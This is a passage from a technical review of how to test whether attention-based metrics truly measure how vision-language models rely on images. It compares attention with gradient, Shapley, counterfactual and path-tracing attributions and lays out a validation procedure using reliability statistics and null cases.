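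Raw preferences vary even more. On MC², Qwen2-VL-7B follows the image in 16% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 60%, but on the coloured shapes Qwen2-VL follows it more often than Qwen2.5-VL. In Basavaraj and Chandel's test, Qwen2-VL-7B follows the image 53% of the time. These differences may not come only from the pictures and texts, because the prompts also differ and Basavaraj and Chandel ran a compressed version of the model. Still, an attention metric that gave Qwen2-VL the same value on all three datasets would not track how often its answers follow the image.

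The choice of layer also matters when the image and text conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the leading answer through the layers. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it switched between the text's answer and the image's answer 1.43 times on average when Δ*H* was close to the balance point, and 0.71 times otherwise. Attention measured in one layer may therefore come from a point where the leading answer is not the final one, particularly on the items where a prediction would be most useful.

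Researchers could test whether a preference carries over to new data by estimating the relation between Δ*H* and text-following on one dataset, then using it to predict how often the model follows the text on another. They could then add the image attention share as a predictor. If this makes the prediction more accurate, attention contains information about the model's choice beyond the difficulty of the two inputs. If it doesn't, the AUROC values of 0.69 to 0.77 may mostly reflect which questions had hard pictures and easy texts.

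## Agreement with other measures of input importance

Removing the image tests how much a model depends on the image as a whole. Other methods estimate the importance of each word or image patch, so researchers can compare these estimates with attention weights token by token. Agreement supports an attention metric if the two measures have different weaknesses. For example, deleting a word to measure its importance can leave an ungrammatical sentence, but attention weights computed on the intact sentence don't have this problem. If both measures rank the same words highest, a shared flaw is unlikely to explain the agreement.

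Two attention formulas can agree simply because they contain the same weights. Cunningham and Cirone tested attention multiplied by the length of each token's value vector, and a version that also divides by the length of the layer's output. For a given head and current token, the second formula divides every score by the same number, so the two would produce the same ranking even if attention had nothing to do with importance.

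Low agreement is harder to interpret. If two measures have unrelated errors, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with true importance. A correlation of 0.30 could mean that one measure is excellent (0.90) and the other poor (0.33), or that both are mediocre (0.55).

### Attention and word importance in text models

The best-known comparison, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), predates current vision-language models. It studied BiLSTMs, small networks that process a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then sets how much each word's vector contributes to the output.

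They compared the attention weights with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out is the change in the output when the researcher deletes the word. For each text, they compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. The averages for some of their datasets, with a range where the two classes differ, were:

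| Dataset | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, simpler model |
|---|---|---|---|
| newsgroup posts (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| hospital records, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| hospital records, anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

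Attention agreed with the other measures much more on the anaemia records than on the newsgroup posts, so the anaemia results alone would have given far too optimistic a picture of the newsgroup results. Unimportant words ranked in nearly random order could lower all of these values, but they should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On average, the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out was over 0.2 higher than the agreement of either with attention.

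The simpler model in the last column processes each word separately before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in the BiLSTM because it mixes information between words before the attention layer. A high weight on "waste" then applies to a vector that also contains information about the neighbouring words. Transformers, which current vision-language models are built on, mix information between tokens in every layer, so this explanation should apply to them too.

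### Different attention, same output

Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have changed the output. In a negative film review, the BiLSTM attended strongly to "waste". They found another set of weights that focused on "was" and gave practically the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a classifier's output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between the weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence came close to this maximum. An exception was hospital records that the model classified as diabetic, where a few words seem to decide the outcome. They conclude that presenting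 an attention map as the reason for a prediction is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not this second argument. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many different weightings are bound to give the same result. For example, if "awful" and "waste" push the output equally far towards "negative", moving attention from one to the other does not change the output, although both words are good reasons for the prediction.

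Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest is to retrain the model with every word given the same attention weight. This lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. Attention is almost unnecessary for the newsgroup posts, so the very low agreement on that dataset is weak evidence about models that need attention.

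Another test trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies from that change alone. The attention patterns stayed similar on short sentences from film reviews but varied a lot on medical records of patients without diabetes. This variation makes Jain and Wallace's alternative patterns less surprising.

For the third test, they trained a whole model *a* to match the outputs *ŷ* of the original model *b* while using different attention weights *α*:

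$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

Training minimises this quantity. The first term is the distance between the outputs, the second is the difference in attention, and *λ* is the weight on that difference. On the full film reviews, one model trained this way had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original model's attention and an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's 0.902. On the diabetes records, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the F1 score, but a divergence of 0.646 lowered it to 0.690.

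This partly supports Jain and Wallace. Even when a trained model has to produce the attention weights, similar outputs don't guarantee similar attention, although how much the weights can differ depends on the dataset.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without its context. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Full film reviews |
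|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful to another classifier, so they are not arbitrary. But this test measures which words are informative for the task, not which words the BiLSTM relied on. Weights from a human annotator might help that classifier just as much, and they would contain no information about the BiLSTM.

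Later studies narrowed the disagreement but did not settle it. *Attention Is not not Explanation* left question answering to future work. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the trained-adversary method did not produce different attention patterns for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be more constrained in these tasks, or the method may only be failing to find different patterns that exist.

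*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested rankings by how many of the top-ranked items had to be removed before a classifier's decision changed. According to the summary in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), attention multiplied by its gradient ranked words better than attention alone. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried to correct the raw attention weights, by taking vector length into account.

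*Order in the Court* (2021) questions the use of correlation to evaluate attention. It found that explanation methods generally agree little with one another, so attention's failure to match one of them is not very informative. This weakens Jain and Wallace's argument from attention's low correlation with gradients and leave-one-out, though they had already cautioned that neither measure is ground truth.

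### Hiding one image token at a time

For a single attention head, the relation between its weights and the effect of removing a token is exact. Suppose the head's output is *o*, and token *i* has weight *a*<sub>i</sub> and value vector *v*<sub>i</sub>. Masking the token changes the output by

$$\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,\lVert v_i - o\rVert$$

Hiding a token with an attention weight of 0.18 changes the head's output by 0.44 if the token's value vector is at distance 2 from that output. If the value vector equals the output, hiding the token changes nothing, whatever its weight. The effect of hiding a token therefore depends on both its attention weight and how far its value vector is from the head's output.

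*From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) compared these components as ways to choose which image tokens to remove in Qwen3.5. On average over seven benchmarks, the model kept 89.8% of its performance with attention alone, 81.6% with the distance alone and 90.3% with the full formula, so attention is a good approximation of the full formula for this purpose. However, all the scores fed into the same second selection step, which may have reduced some of the differences. Deciding which tokens can be removed is also easier than measuring how much an answer relies on the image.

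Fan and colleagues measured how masking each image token in LLaVA changed the attention output at the last input token. They chose this over attention weights partly because of attention sinks. Both approaches measure an effect within one layer, which later layers may cancel or amplify.

Repeating the measurement on slightly altered versions of a picture can help identify useful image tokens. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) changed the colour of the padding around a picture, added mild noise or rescaled it. The ranking of image tokens by attention changed markedly, although these alterations shouldn't matter. In a sports picture, tokens on the players and the ball kept their high attention, while some less informative regions received high attention only in certain versions. Among tokens with similar average attention, stability helped to distinguish the useful ones. When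 the model could keep only a few tokens, discarding those with unstable attention worked better than discarding those with low attention.

### Shapley values with two inputs

Like the removal tests in the previous section, leave-one-out fails when two inputs contain the same information. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging an input's effect over different combinations of the other inputs. For an image and a text, with *v* as the model's score for a fixed answer, the image's value is

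$$\phi_{\text{image}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{image}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{text})\big]$$

The formula for the text is the same, with the two inputs swapped. In the first column of the invented example below, the text is a question about a picture, and the model needs both. In the second column, the text is a document that gives the same answer as the picture, and the question always stays in place.

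| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| score with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| score with the image only | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| score with the text only | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| score with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| leave-one-out, image / text | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0 / 0 |
| Shapley value, image / text | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.40 / 0.40 |
| interaction | +0.50 | −0.80 |

The Shapley values add up to the total gain of 0.80 whether the model needs both inputs or either one is enough. The leave-one-out values add up to 1.30 in the first case and 0 in the second.

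The interaction is the part of the gain that neither input produces alone. It equals the score with both inputs, minus the two single-input scores, plus the score with neither. Shapley values give half of it to each input. In the first column, the image's 0.35 consists of 0.10 from the image alone and 0.25 from the interaction. Reporting only that "the model relies 44% on the image" would not show that the image adds little without the question.

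An attention share can't reveal an interaction between inputs, because it divides a fixed total. Applying the Shapley formula to attention doesn't help. If the score of a set of tokens is the sum of their attention weights, adding a token always raises the score by that token's weight. The resulting Shapley values are just rescaled attention weights, as *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) points out, so they can't serve as an independent check on attention.

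### Text dominance by different measures

In early studies of image-text models, Cao and colleagues (2020) concluded from attention weights that text dominates, while Frank and colleagues (2021) removed parts of the input and measured the effect on the models' predictions. Parcalabescu and Frank's MM-SHAP (2023) computes a Shapley value for every text token and image patch, then adds up the values for each modality. The results vary by model and dataset, which is evidence against a general rule that text dominates.

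According to *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), previous work, including these perturbation studies, shows that models often rely more on one modality, usually language. Perturbation methods and attention therefore often give the same result, that models rely mostly on text. This is weak support for an attention metric, because any measure biased towards text would give that result too. A stronger test would check whether attention and MM-SHAP rank models and datasets in the same order.

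The two measures must also cover the same tokens. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which adapts the method to speech recognition from sound and video, leaves out prompt and special tokens. An image attention share that counts a start token in its total has a different denominator and might disagree for that reason alone.

### Checking the measures on models with known reliance

Gradients and Shapley values need validation too. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers whose correct reliance is known in advance. Each input combined a picture of a coloured digit with a text record that contained an unrelated number. One classifier had to predict the label from the picture, and another had to predict it from the text. They then checked how often each method named the right modality, using 100 inputs per classifier:

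| Method | Right for the picture classifier | Right for the text classifier | Image share, picture classifier | Image share, text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input × gradient | 94% | 12% | 84% | 77% |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7% | 40% | 63% | 52% |
| MM-SHAP | 28% | 97% | 45% | 35% |
| InterSHAP | 100% | 100% | 91% | 2% |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100% | 100% | 88% | 5% |

MM-SHAP's excellent score on the text classifier does not show that it is accurate, because a method that always output "text" would score 100% there. MM-SHAP is biased toward text, and the gradient method has the opposite bias. An attention metric that agreed with either method on these classifiers would often be wrong.

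MM-SHAP's image share moves in the right direction, from 35% to 45%, so it could rank these two classifiers correctly and still be wrong about which modality dominates in one of them. The gap may be small because MM-SHAP adds up absolute values, so estimation errors in many tokens accumulate instead of cancelling out.

Hasić and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), first searches for a slightly edited picture and text that together change the classifier's prediction. It then scores the four combinations of original and edited inputs and reports the effects of the image, the text and their interaction separately. Its advantage over InterSHAP is that the edits show which parts of the input mattered. When the researchers planted a small marker in the corner of some pictures, CMA's edits matched the marker's location almost exactly. InterSHAP identified the dominant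 modality equally well in this test, so that task doesn't require CMA's edits.

The experiment does not include attention metrics, although these classifiers would be well suited to testing them. The classifiers are also artificial because each needs only one input, whereas most questions about pictures need both.

### Objections to removal and replacement

Shapley values also have the problem that a replacement can suggest an answer. For example, a blank grey picture does this when the question is about a grey bus. If this raises the text-only score in the first column of the worked example from 0.30 to 0.60, the image's Shapley value drops from 0.35 to 0.20 and its share from 44% to 25%, even though the model treats the original picture the same way.

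CMA uses realistic edits to reduce this problem, but its values still depend on which edits the search finds. Pairing an original picture with edited text can also produce a contradictory input that the model would rarely encounter. The effects measured on such an input are real, but they may not reflect how the model behaves on ordinary inputs.

Computing time is another limitation. Testing every combination of two inputs takes four runs of the model, but 576 image tokens have about 10<sup>173</sup> combinations, so token-level methods have to sample a tiny fraction of them. CMA takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, mainly to generate the edits. Reading attention weights takes a single run, which makes an attention metric attractive if a slower method has validated it on a sample.

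CMA works without access to a model's internals, as long as the provider returns answer probabilities. Hasić and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash through a commercial service, using 47 dermatology cases. The text's share rose from 30% with the shortest case descriptions to 53% with the longest, while the image's share fell from 42% to 16%. The interaction made up 28% to 38%.

The share of attention on the image would probably appear to agree with CMA here simply because longer texts lower that share. A fair comparison would need descriptions of equal length.

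### Attention and visual dependency during reasoning

Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, tracked attention and dependence on the image together while models wrote out their reasoning. After *n* tokens of the response, they removed the image tokens and compared the model's probabilities *p* for the next token with the probabilities *q* it gave without the image. They used the Hellinger distance:

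$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the model's output distributions with and without the image are identical, and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, if the model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with the image and 0.5 each without it, the distance is 0.32.

On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, both measures fell sharply as the response got longer. After about 300 tokens, attention to the image was 20% to 30% of its initial level. OpenVLThinker-7B, a Qwen2.5-VL model trained further for reasoning, had lower values on both measures than the original model.

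This is useful evidence because the dependency measure doesn't use attention weights. But two quantities that both fall over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Jian and colleagues average the weight per image token, which tends to fall as the text gets longer because attention is spread over more tokens. With a prompt of 650 tokens and perfectly even attention, 300 further tokens would reduce the average to 68% of its initial value (own calculation). This dilution therefore explains some of the drop in attention, but not all of it.

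Both measures can also miss indirect dependence on the image. If the model has already written "the bus is red", the next words can use that information without the image, so direct attention and measured dependency can both be low even though the answer still depends on the image through the earlier sentence. The measures might also agree only because both change over the course of the answer. To test this, researchers could compare words at similar positions and check whether those with more attention also have a higher dependency.

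Jian and colleagues also rewarded a model during training for keeping its attention on the image in the second half of its response, if the answer was correct. This reward improved accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points across five benchmarks and two model sizes, which suggests that sustained attention to the image can be useful. However, because training rewarded high attention values, they are no longer good evidence that this model relies on the image.

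How much a token depends on the picture can vary greatly, even between neighbouring tokens. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo et al., 2025) compared each token's probability given the original picture with its probability given a completely blurred one. The probabilities hardly changed for punctuation and the later parts of a name such as "Leonardo da Vinci", because the preceding text already made those tokens likely. An average over the whole response therefore includes many tokens that hardly depend on the picture.

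The share of whole answers that depend little on the image varies by model and dataset. On MMVP, a benchmark of images that a standard vision encoder confuses, 25.3% of LLaVA-1.5's answers lost less than 30% of their probability when the picture was blurred, compared with 3.3% of Cambrian's. On MMStar, another benchmark designed to require the image, the figures were 7.5% and 4.2%. An attention metric that tracks image reliance should show a much larger gap between these models on MMVP than on MMStar.

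### Following the image's influence through the reasoning

A newer comparison tests attention-based rankings by removing tokens and includes indirect influence. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, had Qwen3-VL-8B write a response, ranked the input tokens with eight methods, and removed or restored the tokens in that order. If a ranking is good, removing its top tokens quickly makes the original response unlikely (a low deletion score), and restoring them quickly makes it likely again (a high insertion score). On MMMU, four of the methods scored:

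| Method | Image tokens only: insertion | Image tokens only: deletion | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.543 | 0.482 | 0.368 | 0.315 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.627 | 0.444 | 0.604 | 0.241 |
| AttnLRP | 0.612 | 0.419 | 0.615 | 0.191 |
| VTRACE | 0.665 | 0.379 | 0.660 | 0.159 |

Attention Rollout multiplies attention weights across layers. It did fairly well at ranking image tokens alone, with the second-best insertion score of the eight methods on this benchmark, but was weaker at ranking image and text tokens together. ReAGent, which replaces tokens and measures the effect without using attention weights, did worst in all four columns, so intervening on the input doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

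Yuan and colleagues' own method, VTRACE, adds up an image patch's influence on the response along every path. In an invented example, a patch influences the answer directly with a strength of 0.05. It also influences the word "badge" in the reasoning with a strength of 0.5, and "badge" influences the answer with a strength of 0.6. The total is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35, seven times the direct influence. VTRACE also adjusts the weight of longer paths. In a real example, a patch showing an officer's cap, which supported the answer, ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct influence, 51st by the strongest path and 2nd by all paths together.

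VTRACE also corrects the balance between image and text. It masks the image, the text, and then both, computes two-input Shapley values as in the worked example, and rescales the image tokens' scores to match those values. Removing this correction lowered the average insertion score for image and text together from 0.610 to 0.602, while removing the indirect paths lowered it much further, to 0.470.

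VTRACE still uses attention weights to calculate the strength of each link, but multiplies them by how closely each token's value vector aligns with the layer's output. Its success suggests that the weights hold useful information that simply summing or averaging them discards.

The test somewhat favours VTRACE, because VTRACE uses masking to set the balance between modalities and the test also removes tokens. This problem is worse for the heatmaps of Xing and colleagues, who choose the important pixels by directly optimising deletion and insertion, then use the same two scores to compare their heatmaps with other methods. A more independent evaluation would rank the tokens with each method, replace the top-ranked region with a realistic alternative, such as a bus of another colour, and check whether the answer changes to match.

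## A procedure for testing an attention metric

Most studies of attention metrics include one or two checks, and different studies use different metrics and models. To find out whether a metric can be trusted, a researcher has to run all of the checks on it. The order matters, partly because the less demanding checks can rule out a metric before anyone runs the more demanding ones, and partly because some decisions are of little use if the researcher makes them after seeing the results.

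### Naming the behaviour and the use

The researcher should pick one behaviour and say how to measure it, because "how the model uses the image" is too vague to test. Image reliance, attention to the right region, correctness and hallucination each need a different outcome measure. For example, image reliance could be measured by the drop in accuracy when a photograph from another question replaces the original.

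Research on benchmarks suggests that this step is often done badly. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of validity. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement). Benchmarks score answers rather than attention weights, but a metric that might replace some benchmark testing, as Bi and colleagues suggest theirs could, needs at least as much justification.

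The kind of consistency a metric needs depends on how it will be used. Ranking models requires only a stable order, but flagging every answer with an image attention share below 0.25 requires 0.25 to mean the same thing on every dataset.

### Fixing the metric in advance

Before running the metric on the test data, the researcher should write down the formula, the order of averaging, the layers and heads, the attention source, the treatment of attention sinks and the prompt template. They should also write down which results would count against the metric. They should do any tuning, such as choosing the best layers, on a dataset not used in the later tests.

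Trying many versions of a metric makes it easy to find one that passes a test by luck. Three attention sources, three ranges of layers, two ways of treating attention sinks and two ways of normalising give 36 versions. If each had an independent 5% chance of passing by accident, the chance that at least one would pass is 84% (own calculation). Real versions overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

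Where no choice is clearly right, the researcher can report results for several. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found that small choices can matter a lot in a related field, the scoring of saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly influenced an image classifier. To score a map, researchers often overwrite pixels in order of their supposed importance and record how quickly the classifier loses confidence. The top-ranked method of making maps changed when Tomsett and colleagues overwrote pixels with random colours instead of the dataset's average colour. When they started with the least important pixels instead, the ranking of the methods reversed, and an edge detector, which ignores the classifier, scored among the best.

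They recommend that developers test such variants and look for ways to make their own metric give misleading results. For image attention share, an obvious case is a head that spreads its attention evenly across all tokens, which gets a high share whatever the picture shows.

### Repeating the measurement when nothing important has changed

The cheapest test is split-half reliability. The researcher divides a dataset's questions at random into two halves, computes the metric for every model on each half, and correlates the two sets of values. Questions about the same picture should stay in the same half, because otherwise the halves are not really separate. Each half contains only half of the data, so the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability *R* of the full dataset from the correlation *r* between the halves:

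$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

If the correlation between halves is 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula gives an estimated reliability of 0.89 for the full set. The correlation from a single split can be unusually high by chance, so it is better to average over several hundred splits.

The same procedure can be applied to heads by correlating scores over heads instead of models, or by counting how many of the top heads the halves share. The result is also a useful ceiling for other comparisons. Kadir and Sonntag divide each overlap between selections of heads by the overlap between halves. The selections kept 86% of the attainable overlap when the image collection changed and 50% when the attention source changed.

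A single answer can't be split into halves, so if the metric is meant to flag individual answers, the researcher has to measure the same questions again with different wording or slightly resized pictures, and check that the questions keep the same ranking on the metric. Resizing is a stricter test for Qwen models than for LLaVA-1.5 because it changes the number of image tokens for Qwen models but not for LLaVA-1.5. If a smaller picture is too blurry to read, the model's behaviour may change, and then the metric should change too. Comparing only questions whose answers stay the same reduces this problem.

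Even a nearly perfect split-half result doesn't show what a metric measures. For example, *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of text generation, scored the novelty and diversity of language models' texts, each in three ways: with an AI judge, by the distance between embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), and by shared sequences of words. The study averaged each score for 60 combinations of model, dataset and generation method, and split the prompts in half 500 times.

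All six measures had a correlation between halves of 0.97 to 0.99, but over the same 60 averages, the three measures of diversity correlated with one another at only 0.55 to 0.67. Random error in the averages can't explain correlations this low, because in the usual model of measurement error, the correlation between two measures can be as high as the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.98 here (own calculation). All three measures are called "diversity", but each consistently captures something slightly different. For the same reason, an image attention share and an MDI could differ on which models use the image, even if each gives almost the same result when repeated.

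### Three models on three datasets

The next step is to compare several models on several datasets. Suppose a researcher measures these image attention shares (invented figures):

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

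Every value is the overall mean plus a model effect, a dataset effect and a remainder. For model A on dataset 1, that is 0.35 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0 = 0.20. The remainder is zero in all nine cells because each dataset shifts all three models by the same amount. The variance is 0.0025 between models and 0.01 between datasets, so models account for 20% of the total variance and datasets for 80%.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) turns this split into a reliability coefficient. With *V*<sub>M</sub>, *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>R</sub> for the variances of models, datasets and remainder, it has two main forms:

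$$\text{ICC}_{\text{ranking}} = \frac{V_M}{V_M+V_R} = 1.0, \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{V_M}{V_M+V_D+V_R} = 0.20$$

The first form of the ICC measures whether models keep their relative positions, and the second measures whether they keep their values. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour* uses a customary scale for human participants, on which an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.9 is excellent. The same nine numbers therefore rate as excellent under one form and poor under the other. A paper that reports "an ICC of 1.0" without naming the form could lead readers to reuse a threshold that works on only one dataset.

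*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing the ranking and agreement forms along with a third, classical one, which treats differences between datasets as random noise. If the ranking form is larger than the agreement form, there is a systematic shift and the classical form is misleading. Here the classical form is −0.09 (own calculation), which would suggest that the metric has no reliability. The shift isn't necessarily an error, because dataset 3 may contain questions that make every model rely more on the picture.

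The ICC also depends on which models the researcher includes. If the models' means were twice as far apart, at 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, the agreement form would rise from 0.20 to 0.50 (own calculation), although the metric would be no more precise. The variances are therefore worth reporting as well as the ratio.

In real data the remainder is not zero, because it includes both random error and real changes in how models compare across datasets, such as one model attending unusually strongly to charts. Measuring each cell separately on two halves of the questions estimates the random error. If the remainder is much larger than the disagreement between halves, the models' relative positions depend on the dataset.

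Averages can also hide disagreement between individual questions. Tomsett and colleagues ranked methods of making saliency maps separately on each of 10,000 pictures. They measured agreement between the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all the rankings are the same and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. The highest value was 0.48, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. Yet the averages over all pictures had very narrow margins of error, so the overall ranking looked firm. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small classifier on one dataset and warn against generalising from it, but the same calculation can be applied to attention metrics by ranking models separately on each question.

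None of this involves the models' behaviour yet. Suppose the researcher now replaces the pictures and finds these average losses in accuracy:

| | Mean image attention share | Accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 20 points |
| Model B | 0.35 | 5 points |
| Model C | 0.40 | 12 points |

Model A has the lowest image share on every dataset but relies on the image the most. The rank correlation between share and loss is −0.5 (own calculation). Anyone using the metric to find the model that relies most on the image would wrongly choose C on all three datasets. Three models are too few to conclude that a higher share generally means less reliance, but if the losses are accurate, they are enough to show that a ranking can be stable across datasets and still be wrong.

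### Null cases

In a null case, the researcher removes what the metric is supposed to depend on and checks whether the metric changes. This tests whether something else, such as position, prompt layout or attention sinks, could explain the metric's stability.

#### Randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed the same even though the learned weights were gone. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which explains why they had seemed convincing.

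In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained classifiers to memorise them. These classifiers could only guess on new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. For some other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the maps from integrated gradients, but their correlation with the original maps dropped to about zero when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer.

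The equivalent for an attention metric is to randomise the language model's weights. Freshly initialised heads usually have scores close to zero, so they should spread their attention almost evenly. The share of attention they give to the image would then depend only on the token counts, so an untrained model could pass the stability tests more easily than a trained one.

A trained model will probably give a different value, so this test is easy to pass. A harder version randomises only the small network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. The attention heads keep their trained weights, but the image tokens no longer carry usable content. If the image share hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what those tokens represent. A change is harder to interpret, because the randomised network produces unusual vectors that might become attention sinks.

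*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the randomised-weights test also depends on the data, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when the task is designed so that different objects in the same picture determine different answers. This makes sense, because almost any map will highlight a single object on an empty background. A test of attention to the relevant region should likewise use pictures with several plausible regions.

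*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher runs the complete method, including any selection of heads, on *B* randomised models and counts the number *b* that score at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

For a metric of location, the score could be the AUROC for finding the marked region. With 99 randomised models, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.01. The same formula gives the *p*-values for Kadir and Sonntag's random heads, where 20 draws were too few. Full randomisation rules out artefacts that an untrained network would also produce, though the paper argues that it rules out all artefacts of this kind. An untrained network would not attend to a sink as a trained model does, so a metric that mostly reflects the sink could still pass.

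#### Blank, shuffled and swapped images

Replacing each picture with a blank one of the same size removes the content but keeps the prompt layout. If all nine values in the worked example were 0.02 lower with blank pictures, the ranking ICC would still be 1.0 and the agreement ICC would still be 0.20. The stable ranking would then not depend on what the pictures show. Researchers could routinely report the ICC for blank pictures next to the one for real pictures.

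Because blank pictures are unusual inputs, researchers should also alter real ones. Shuffling a picture's patches keeps its colours and textures but destroys its layout. The shuffled picture is a null case for "What is left of the chair?" but not for "What colour is the bus?", which the model can still answer. Swapping pictures between questions keeps every picture natural and breaks only its link to the question.

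Swapping the picture could raise or lower the image's share of attention. A model asked about a dog that isn't there might search the picture for longer, so the share might rise. The researcher should therefore state the expected change before running the test. If the metric measures attention to the relevant region, attention to the region that contained the dog in the original should fall. If that region gets just as much attention in the new picture, the metric reflects position and not the dog.

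#### Matched token counts

Differences in text length alone could produce the dataset effect in the worked example. Suppose each image has 576 tokens, while the text has 120 tokens on dataset 1, 70 on dataset 2 and 45 on dataset 3. If a head in model A gives an image token the same weight relative to a text token on all three datasets, its image share rises from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.40. Under the same assumptions, the shares would be 0.25, 0.36 and 0.47 for model B, and 0.30, 0.42 and 0.53 for model C (own calculation). These values are close to those in the table.

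The remedy, as in He and colleagues' DSMD, is to compare only inputs with similar token counts. If that leaves too few questions, the researcher can pad the shorter prompts with neutral text and check that the answers stay the same. Token counts often can't be matched between models, so it helps to compare each model's attention share with the share it would have under perfectly even attention, but this doesn't remove the effects of averaging over heads.

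### Predicting behaviour on unseen datasets

A metric that passes the null cases still has to predict the behaviour the researcher named at the start. To test this, the researcher estimates the relation between metric and behaviour on some datasets and checks whether it holds, without adjustment, on the others. The metric should also improve on simple predictors such as prompt length, question type and the model's confidence.

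#### Averages and individual questions

The result can depend on whether the researcher correlates dataset averages or individual questions. Suppose that one model has these results on three datasets, with each dataset's questions divided into those with a below-average and those with an above-average image share (invented figures):

| | Lower half: image share | Lower half: accuracy lost without the image | Upper half: image share | Upper half: accuracy lost without the image |
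|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.15 | 8 points | 0.25 | 2 points |
| Dataset 2 | 0.25 | 18 points | 0.35 | 12 points |
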